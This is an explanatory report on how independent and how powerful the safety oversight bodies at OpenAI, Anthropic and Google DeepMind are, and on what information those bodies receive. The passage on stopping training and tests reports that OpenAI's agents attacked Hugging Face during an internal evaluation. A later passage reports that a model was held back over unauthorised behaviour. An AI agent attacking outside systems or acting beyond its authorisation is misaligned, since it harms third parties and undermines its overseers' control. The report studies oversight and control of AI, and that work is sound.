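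The trustees' control of the board is also limited. The trust has four of the seven board seats, but one of them needs additional approval, so the trustees can fill only three on their own. The general vote elects the other three directors, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the seven founders hold 50.1 percent of that vote through their holding company.

The trust has already lost its majority once because of a vacancy. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, gave directors chosen by the trust a majority on the board. Jay Kreps, another director chosen by the trust, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen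 by shareholders, and under the charter at the time the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months the trust had the right to a majority but did not have one, though it could have restored its majority by electing a director.

Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee, and in October 2026 its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both. Trustees who own no shares in the company can remove them from the board, but executives cannot. Their appointment and removal are therefore further from management's control than those of OpenAI's committee were in 2024. The committee is still an internal body, since its members have duties to Anthropic, which also designed the trust, wrote its rules and chose the people who started the chain of appointments.

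### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind makes less effort to separate its reviewers from management. In April 2025, it described its two main councils in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior director, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council, which recommends measures against the risks of future, more general systems. The company did not explain how it chose the other members, how long they served or who could remove them.

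Without such rules, council members are subject to the usual rules for employees. Managers can move them to another job, and those managers answer to Alphabet's chief executive, who answers to a board that the founders can elect with their own votes. An operating chief who chairs the council can find engineers to fix a problem the same day, which a university professor with a board seat cannot do, but she is also responsible for product launches.

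On March 26, 2019, Google announced an external advisory council on AI with eight members. Employees protested against one of them, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and on April 4 Google closed the whole council before it had held a meeting. The members were outsiders, but they had little protection because Google could end the council as easily as it had created it.

| Body | Who appoints members | Who can remove them | Executives among the members |
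|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | The board; since October 2025, the Foundation's board | The same board | None since September 2024 |
| Anthropic's trustees | The existing trustees, after notice to a board committee | The other trustees, by not renewing a one-year term | None |
| Anthropic's trust-elected directors | The trustees, with extra approval for one seat | The trustees | None |
| Google DeepMind's councils | The company | The company | Executives lead both councils |

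### Borrowing protection from independent agencies

Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, proposes making internal reviewers harder to remove, following the model of independent US government agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The president can dismiss the Federal Reserve's governors only for a serious reason, or "cause", which does not include a disagreement about interest rates. The governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the Federal Reserve funds itself with interest from its own securities instead of an annual grant from Congress.

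There are seven governors, so a seat normally opens every two years and a president fills about two in a four-year term. By comparison, every seat on Anthropic's trust has a one-year term.

Caputo would apply this below the board, to the teams that supply its information. OpenAI's Preparedness Team tests models for dangerous capabilities and reports to a Safety Advisory Group, which decides what goes to the leadership and the board. In 2024 the chief executive appointed the group's members and chair after consulting the board. Members rotated yearly and had no protection from dismissal. The directors meant to counterbalance the chief executive therefore relied for information on people the chief executive had chosen. Caputo recommends that the board ratify these appointments, that members be protected from removal, and that OpenAI set aside money for the work in a fund that does not depend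 on the company's growth.

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* describes how, in October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the SSC. Under a rule like Caputo's, if it covered their jobs, the company would have had to state a cause and defend it before the board. The board might still have accepted the company's case, but it would have heard both sides before anyone was dismissed.

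A rule that directors can be removed only for cause would have helped much less in November 2023. The directors who dismissed Altman did not need protection from him. They lost because the company could not operate without its staff and money, and the rule would not have changed that.

A company can also withdraw this protection. If its promise not to remove committee members without cause is only an internal policy, the board can delete it at its next meeting. The Federal Reserve's governors have the same protection by statute, which a president cannot repeal alone. To be worth much, a company's protection would have to be in a charter or contract that management cannot change by itself, and someone other than management would have to decide what counts as cause. Even then, a court is more likely to award a wrongly dismissed employee money than to reinstate them.

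Long terms also protect bad appointments. If a chief executive picks a compliant chair for the advisory group and the rules then protect that chair for ten years, the group is worse off than before. The board therefore has to ratify appointments before long terms protect them. Separate funding also leaves a gap, because reviewers on a secure salary still gain from a successful launch if they hold the company's shares. Anthropic deals with this for its trustees by giving them no equity.

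Caputo admits that the scheme would slow decisions and take resources from other work, and that American courts have turned against independent agencies. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that the president must be free to dismiss the head of the consumer finance agency. That ruling is about presidential power, so it does not stop a private company from accepting limits on its own power. More importantly, Caputo says that some external regulation would still be necessary even with all these protections.

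### Evidence from banks

The best evidence that internal bodies can reduce risk comes from banking. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) examines whether large American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with a powerful risk function took fewer dangerous risks from 1995 to 2010.

They built an index of how much standing the risk function had. It covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer and among the five best-paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. They treated pay as a sign of importance, on the theory that traders are more likely to listen to a risk officer who earns nearly as much as the chief executive. The index also covered the board's risk committee, including whether any of its independent directors had banking experience and whether it met more often than such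 committees at other banks. They then combined these measures into one number using a statistical method called principal component analysis.

Banks with a higher score before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and share returns, and lower tail risk (the danger of rare but very large losses) during it. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk by a bank's average share return on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Over the full period, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

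A developer could fairly cite this, because it suggests that an internal body's design, rank and expertise matter, and that the benefits appear in the kind of rare disaster that worries critics of AI companies. Outsiders could use it too, by asking how the head of safety's pay compares with the chief executive's, how often the board safety committee meets, and how many of its members have built or tested AI models. A committee with Kolter and Christiano would do well on expertise.

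However, the study shows a correlation, and banks choose their own risk managers. A cautious chief executive may both hire a strong risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, in which case some of the reduction in losses attributed to the risk officer is due to the chief executive's caution. Using the previous year's score makes it less likely that the losses shaped the score, but a new chief executive or a change in the bank's culture could still have affected both the score and the losses. A developer that promoted its head of safety just to improve such a score might see no benefit.

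The index also measures standing more than independence. A risk officer among the five best-paid executives is powerful, but the bank still appoints, pays and can dismiss that person. Every bank in the study also had outside supervisors, because the Federal Reserve oversees bank holding companies. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore compared banks with strong and weak internal controls, all under outside oversight. Their results support giving internal bodies more power but cannot show what would happen if those bodies replaced the supervisors.

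Banks' losses are also easier to observe than AI risks. A bad loan eventually appears in the accounts, while a dangerous flaw in a model may stay hidden until somebody exploits it. Nobody has yet done a comparable study of AI developers, and one would be hard to do with so few frontier companies.

### Signs that members are not independent

Outsiders can find most of these signs in charters, stock exchange filings and company announcements, but none of them proves that a member has acted badly.

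- An executive sits on the body or attends every meeting, so that members never discuss management without management in the room.
- Members review work they ran, as five of OpenAI's staff did in the summer of 2024, or plans they voted for as directors.
- The people under review can remove a reviewer, or let a short term lapse, without giving a reason.
- A member's main employer does business with the company. D'Angelo's Quora, for instance, runs an app called Poe that offers OpenAI's models alongside those of its competitors. Whether such a tie is material depends on the sums, which the company should disclose.
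- A former employee on the body still holds the company's shares.
- Seats stay empty for months when the vacancy gives management more votes or a tie-break.
- The company calls the body independent but does not publish its current members, their terms or the reasons why people left.

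## Check whether the body can stop a release

Independent members make little difference if the company can ignore them. Companies tend to describe a committee's power with vague words such as "oversee" and "review", so it is more useful to read the charters, frameworks and contracts that set out what happens when the committee objects.

### Four levels of power

An internal body can have one of four powers over a release:

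- **Advise:** the company may ask for the body's opinion and may ignore it.
- **Be consulted:** the company has to hear the body before deciding, but can then overrule it.
- **Delay:** the body can hold a release until the company meets some condition.
- **Forbid:** the body can stop a release for as long as it sees fit, and no executive can overrule it.

In the imagined release with the router attack, nobody would have had to consult a purely advisory body. A body with a right to be consulted could have told the senior executive that nobody had tested the filter, but the executive could still have launched. A body with the power to delay could have held the launch until the red team attacked the model again. A body that could forbid the release could also have rejected the second test as unconvincing.

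The strength of a power to delay a release depends on who decides whether the condition for release has been met. The body can hold a model back indefinitely if it makes that decision itself, but it has little more than a right to be consulted if management decides.

If a launch needs the body's approval, it can't go ahead while the body does nothing. But if the body has to object to stop a launch, a part-time committee can miss its chance because the test results arrived late.

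### What OpenAI announced in 2024

OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that the SSC would, "along with the full board, exercise oversight over model launches" and have the authority to delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed".

The first phrase could mean that the committee and the board can each delay a launch, or that the committee needs the board's support to do so. Altman was still a director, so in the second case he could vote on whether to delay his own product. The announcement also did not specify who decides whether a concern has been resolved.

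The committee's formal powers come from a resolution the board adopted on September 15, 2024, the day before the announcement. OpenAI has not published the resolution.

In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) quotes Kolter, the committee's chair, as saying that it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Strictly speaking, someone else has to grant a request, so the committee may not be able to impose a delay itself. Kolter may just have been polite, since a chair who can compel a company would normally ask first. OpenAI had not published enough by then to settle whether the committee had that power.

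### What the attorneys general added in 2025

OpenAI's parent is a Delaware nonprofit with charitable assets in California, so it needed the attorneys general of both states not to object to its restructuring. Each attorney general obtained commitments about the SSC in return. California's are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27. Delaware's are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), published the next day.

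Under both, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within the risk thresholds that OpenAI set for itself. This matters because thresholds cover only the dangers that someone anticipated. This commitment does not include the words "along with the full board".

Under the California memorandum, the nonprofit and the company also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Together, the power to halt and the approval right put the SSC at the top of the scale, at least on paper. When its members decide safety and security matters, they, like the company's directors, may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

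The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the materials its directors regularly receive, plus any others they get on safety. He has no vote at those meetings, and his power comes from the committee.

According to O'Brien, Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. If that is right, the September 2024 announcement understated the committee's powers, and the main benefit of the agreements is that OpenAI can no longer remove those powers quietly.

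The approval right is harder to assess than the power to halt. The memorandum describes the right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, but outsiders do not know what that practice was. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. If management can classify a launch as an ordinary product decision, the launch may not need the committee's approval.

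The agreements also call for a second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board within a year. Christiano's appointment in September 2026 seems to satisfy Delaware's version, which requires two such directors, including the chair. California's text refers to "at least one current [nonprofit] director". Read literally, that means someone already on the board in October 2025, and Christiano was not.

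### Who can enforce the agreements

The memorandum is much stronger than an internal policy because California's attorney general can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and because both sides must agree in writing to end the memorandum.

OpenAI must also notify California before any material change to the committee's authority, and promptly hand over the contract and any material amendments. The memorandum requires 21 days' notice for some other events, such as a change of control or moving the headquarters out of California, but sets no minimum notice period for changes to the committee's authority. In principle, OpenAI could give notice one day and make the change the next, although the attorney general could then argue in court that the company had promised to preserve the power to halt releases.

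The state's regular contact with OpenAI mostly bypasses the SSC. The company's senior staff meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee are available twice a year. The memorandum doesn't provide for meetings with the SSC, so if the SSC lost an argument with management, the attorney general might hear about it only from management.

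The nonprofit itself could enforce the approval contract. But Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board, so the decision to sue the company would have fallen almost entirely to the company's own directors. Christiano's arrival improves this only slightly.

Users and employees are not parties to the memorandum and have no obvious way to enforce it. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, so one official decides whether to act.

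### The decision path at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds for models with dangerous capabilities. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews the safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group can recommend approving the release, running more tests or adding protections. OpenAI's leadership must consult the group but can accept or reject its recommendation, and the SSC oversees leadership's decision. The framework also lets the board reverse a decision, but it does not require the SSC's approval for every launch.

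That role is weaker than the one in the 2025 agreements. Not For Private Gain notes that by September 2026 OpenAI had not updated the framework to mention the committee's power to halt a release, or even that the company and the nonprofit now have separate boards. Kolter has mentioned a "final review" by the committee, which suggests that it does look at major models before launch.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law. The only role it gives the SSC is to receive material updates to the framework "for oversight". It refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for details of release decisions. The committee's strongest power is in an agreement with the states, not in this document, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy AI regulators.

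The staff who do the underlying tests may also have changed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### The decision paths at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

A policy can set conditions for halting a release or development without specifying who can enforce them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers as of December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set conditions for both, while Amazon and xAI set them only for releases.

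Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was in force at the time of METR's comparison. Under it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decided whether a model and its safeguards were acceptable. In 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. If the chief executive and the officer chose to go ahead, they shared the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before doing so.

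The release did not need approval from the board or the trust. Their remaining options, dismissing the chief executive or replacing directors, were drastic, and a trustee worried about one model might not want to remove a director over it.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to stop whenever its safeguards fell short, whatever its competitors did. As a result, reviewers in every body in the chain now have to persuade colleagues that a pause is wise, because they can no longer point to a rule that requires one.

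Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, staff write a safety case when a model reaches a capability level that the company considers critical. A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. General release has to wait until a governance body finds the case adequate. That body can therefore block a release, but the framework doesn't specify which body decides on a given safety case. Executives lead the two main councils, so management may in effect be approving its own safety case.

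| Body | Highest power in its documents | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Be consulted | OpenAI's leadership |
| OpenAI's SSC | Forbid, under the 2025 agreements | No executive; the nonprofit's board could try to change its powers after notifying California |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Forbid, under version 2.2 | The board |
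| Anthropic's trust | Receive the decision before release, under version 2.2 | The chief executive and the officer |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Forbid, if they are the body reviewing the safety case | Google's senior management |

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. The board's history shows how a company can bypass an approval step.

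In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 with users in India before the board had approved it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the test in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell did not think the model was a huge risk. She worried about the precedent, because she thought OpenAI needed processes that "we know are being followed reliably" before its models became more powerful. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she also said that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

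Campbell is right about precedent. Skipping the review matters even though the test in India apparently did little damage. A company has the least excuse for skipping review in a harmless case, and here the review would only have taken Microsoft some time.

The other dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, was asked to assume that this account was true, and testified that a board could not accept such conduct. His testimony does not establish what Altman did.

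The joint board had the power to approve releases, but one went ahead in India without its approval. It's therefore worth asking what physically prevents a launch that a current body hasn't approved. A company could, for instance, set up its release system so that engineers cannot make a model public until the committee's secretary enters a code. None of the published frameworks described above includes such a lock.

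### The well-being council

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, created in October 2025, is at the bottom of the scale because it only advises OpenAI, which makes the decisions. Its eight members are outside specialists in fields such as psychology and child development.

The same month, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for adults. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the council had unanimously opposed the plan at a meeting in January, and that OpenAI had intended to go ahead anyway. Later in March, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely after staff and investors also raised concerns.

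OpenAI eventually did what the council wanted, but it's impossible to say how much the council influenced that outcome. The council's members could only repeat their advice or resign, whereas investors can withhold money and staff can leave. The public learned of the members' objection from a newspaper, not from a council report.

In December 2025, OpenAI planned another advisory body, the Frontier Risk Council. Coulton (2025) reported that it would have cybersecurity practitioners work closely with the company's teams. Such a group can be very useful to engineers, but it would be wrong to cite it as a check on releases.

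### Releases that companies delayed or narrowed

The clearest evidence that an internal body has used its power is Kolter's testimony in the Musk case on May 12, 2026. He said that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that many other times its requests for information before its final review had caused a delay. He also testified that there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, and Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, also reported the two formal requests.

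This counts in OpenAI's favour and refutes the claim that the committee has never done anything. But Kolter did not name the models or give the dates, reasons or lengths of the delays. Holding a model for two days while staff finish a test is very different from a delay that costs the company a quarter's revenue. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the delays were too minor to object to.

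OpenAI has announced other delays without saying which body was behind them. In July 2025 Altman announced on X that OpenAI would postpone a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, to allow more safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) notes that the launch had been set for the following week. Aidan Clark, an OpenAI research leader, explained the caution by saying, "This one can't be deprecated." A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, so a committee's power over open weights is useful only if it can act before the launch. The SSC may have requested this delay, but OpenAI did not say so.

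On August 7, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI slowed the model's development, and a White House official told reporters that the company had voluntarily informed the government of its plans to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*. It released the model two days later with stronger protections against misuse, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

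The release came 27 days after the first announcement. The *Preparedness Framework* did affect the company's actions during that time, because the Critical level requires safeguards during development. However, *Not For Private Gain* points out that OpenAI was supposed to update the framework before any model became Critical, and had not done so. The company therefore had to choose the safeguards for Astra while preparing to launch it. This left the SSC with no written standard to hold management to, although it could have demanded more anyway under the 2025 agreements.

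Later that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Her statement shows that staff concerns can reach the people who decide, but not whether the SSC voted or whether the researchers could have stopped the launch if their managers had disagreed.

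Anthropic has narrowed a release instead of delaying it. In April 2026 it offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, counts about a dozen founding partners, then some 40 more, and 150 by June. It adds that a group on the chat service Discord got in by guessing the model's web address and using a contractor's access. If so, restricting a model is effective only with good security. Anthropic presented the restriction as the company's decision, and it isn't clear what part the board or trust played.

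### Stopping training and tests

The power to stop a release can come too late to prevent harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, running on unreleased models, attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

Not For Private Gain reconstructs the decisions from OpenAI's own disclosures. On June 27, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and the attack followed. OpenAI could have stopped at each of these points before the attack, and none of them was a product launch.

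It isn't publicly known whether the SSC took part in any of these decisions. Its approval right might extend to them, since the memorandum refers to "model development and deployment", but its explicit power to halt covers only releases. Anyone assessing a committee should check whether it can also stop a training run or an experiment.

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This form of training rewards a model for good results. The company also put its largest planned run on hold and, according to Not For Private Gain, restarted it on August 28. OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout and does not name the person or body that ordered the pause or could end it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted at the time that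 OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking precautions but neither was stopping.

The same OpenAI document gives employees a more immediate power. When monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule is sensible because the default is to stop. A board committee could not act that fast, and would be more useful checking afterwards whether staff had followed the rule.

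### Why a lack of vetoes proves little

A committee can have power over releases even if nobody has ever seen it block one, though critics sometimes argue otherwise. If engineers know that the committee will reject a model with an untested filter, they will test the filter first, and the committee will have nothing to reject. Kolter's remark about requests for more data describes this kind of influence, which a count of vetoes doesn't include.

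However, a company cannot cite a lack of vetoes as proof that its committee works well, because a committee that approves everything also issues none. Suppose an observer thinks a committee is equally likely to be strong or powerless. Suppose also that a strong committee would record no vetoes in 80 percent of years, because staff fix most problems beforehand, and a powerless one would never record any. After a year with no vetoes, the chance that the committee is strong falls only slightly, from 50 percent to 44 percent (0.4 / 0.9). If strong committees recorded no vetoes in only 10 percent of years, the chance would fall to 9 percent. The 80 and 10 percent figures are invented, and nobody has the data to replace them.

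The most telling evidence would be a case in which management wanted to launch, the committee refused, and the model stayed unreleased until the committee was satisfied. No such case is public for any of the bodies discussed here. Several records could show whether one exists:

- the planned launch date before the committee met, and the actual date
- the committee's written request and management's reply
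- the recommendation of the Safety Advisory Group, or its equivalent, beside the final decision
- test results and safeguards before and after the committee asked questions
- a list of the releases, training runs and major experiments that the committee never reviewed

A company could publish at least the number of delays and their length in days without revealing secrets. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include such information, along with the resolution that created the committee's powers, in the annual public report that the California memorandum requires.

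Voluntary disclosure has been poor so far. When O'Brien asked Kolter in November 2025 whether OpenAI's committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential. About six months later he answered a similar question under oath in a lawsuit against OpenAI, which is how the public knows that the committee has used its power.

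In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be mandatory before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, and described full safety cases as an aspiration. If each document named the people who accepted it, gave the date and recorded any objections, an outsider with access could see who had been able to stop the run and whether anyone had tried.

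## Check what the body is told

A committee can stop a dangerous release only if somebody tells it about the danger. The directors on a board safety committee rely on the company's staff for test results, incident reports and news of upcoming launches.

### What a briefing leaves out

In the imagined release with the router attack, the directors saw slides that executives had prepared. Suppose the slides described the new filter but didn't mention that nobody had tested it. The directors might have seen almost the same slides if the red team had spent a month attacking the filter, so they couldn't tell from the slides whether anyone had tested it. They could have asked, but only if they suspected something was missing, and the same executives would have answered.

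This can happen without anyone lying. An executive who condenses hundreds of pages of results into ten slides has to leave out nearly all of the detail, and leaves out what seems minor. Part of the committee's job is to check that judgement, but it never sees what the executive left out.

A second source lets a committee catch omissions and estimate how many there are. Suppose management reports 12 safety problems in a year. Internal auditors, working separately, find 10, including 6 that management had already reported. If management reported the same 60 percent of all problems, there were about 20 (12 / 0.6). The two sources together found 16, so about 4 are still unknown to the committee. The committee couldn't make this estimate from management's reports alone. Biologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches. The method assumes that the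 two sources find problems independently. If both mostly find the obvious ones, the true total is higher than 20.

Besides management's briefings, a committee could have four sources of information:

- direct access to staff, including meetings with engineers and testers without their managers
- an internal audit team that reports to the board
- a protected channel through which employees can reach the committee, anonymously if they wish
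- its own advisers, and a budget to pay them, so that someone who works for the committee can read the raw test results

Each has gaps. Frightened staff say little in meetings, auditors mostly see written records, and advisers still need the company to give them access to its files.

### What OpenAI's first board did not know

The board that dismissed Altman in November 2023 had more formal power than any committee discussed so far, but some of its members say they often lacked basic information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" when it launched in November 2022. She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, and that he had on several occasions given it inaccurate information about the company's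 few formal safety processes. In her view, the inaccurate information made it practically impossible for the directors to know how well those processes worked.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied in *The Economist* that ChatGPT was a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a good answer to the charge that the launch was reckless, but a weaker one to Toner's complaint, because ChatGPT became the company's main product. Management can honestly think a launch is too small to mention and be wrong about its importance.

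The directors learned of Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India by chance. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that an employee brought up the test with one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had attended the meeting without mentioning it. Hagey also reported that Altman once told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

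According to Toner, two executives came to the directors in October 2023 with screenshots and documents about Altman's conduct that they had not felt comfortable sharing before. If her account is right, the board got some of its most important evidence from uneasy managers, almost a year after ChatGPT's launch.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or letting Altman answer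 their concerns.

Senator Warren and Representative Trahan described the directors' motives differently in a 2024 letter to Altman about whistleblower protection, which cited news coverage of Toner's account. They attributed his dismissal partly to the board's concerns about commercialising advances too early, according to a report carried by CapEdge.

WilmerHale's findings are compatible with much of what Toner said. Directors who cannot trust the chief executive's reports lack reliable information, whether or not any product is unsafe. OpenAI's summary does not settle whether the board received accurate reports on safety processes, the part of her account that matters most here. Toner had lost her seat and was defending a decision that failed, so her account needs the same caution as the company's.

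In May 2024 Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director who had voted for the dismissal, wrote in *The Economist* that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Their board's experience shows that directors can have the power to remove a chief executive and still learn of a major launch from social media, though one case can't prove their general claim.

### Channels for employees

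OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors when it published the WilmerHale summary. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and other developers asked for more in an open letter. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reports that they wanted to raise concerns inside their companies and with the public without fear of retaliation. The letter also proposed an anonymous route to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

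In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner later said that he had written a memo on the company's poor security, shared it with the board after a serious incident, and received a reprimand for doing so. By his account, OpenAI then looked for a reason to dismiss him and accused him of leaking a document that contained nothing secret. *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, a blog post, goes through these claims and warns that they are only his side of the story. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

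A similar dispute followed in February 2026. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* summarises a report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive after she opposed its plan for erotic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

Outsiders can't tell who was right in either case. A person who raises a safety concern may also have broken a rule, and a company may use a rule as a pretext for removing someone inconvenient. A committee that hears only management's reason for a dismissal can't judge much better than an outsider can.

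Since January 2026, the California law SB 53 has required large frontier developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, and to pass reports and the company's responses to officers and directors at least quarterly. This is an improvement because directors no longer have to rely on an executive choosing to mention a report. But if only three people know of a problem, others may soon work out who reported it.

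### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which examined the attack from outside. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. A week later they published a letter to three groups they regarded as responsible for overseeing safety at the company: the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

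Korbak, Wang and Balesni each also described the reason OpenAI had given. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's and Wang's accounts. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah), a commentary by advocates for whistleblowers, includes Balesni's.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their answer |
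|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Wang | She opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He worked with executives and board members, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

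Korbak and colleagues also deny leaking news of a new, harder-to-monitor model design to the news site The Information. They say the leak undermined their work on agreements between companies to limit such designs. They had heard rumours about a shared memo to the board, but say nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside assessors, avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor, and set clear written rules for how staff may work with outside safety groups. The last would help even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because employees would know what they may share and the company could show that someone broke the rules.

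In a short public explanation on October 9, OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini's magazine, *Fortune*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons.

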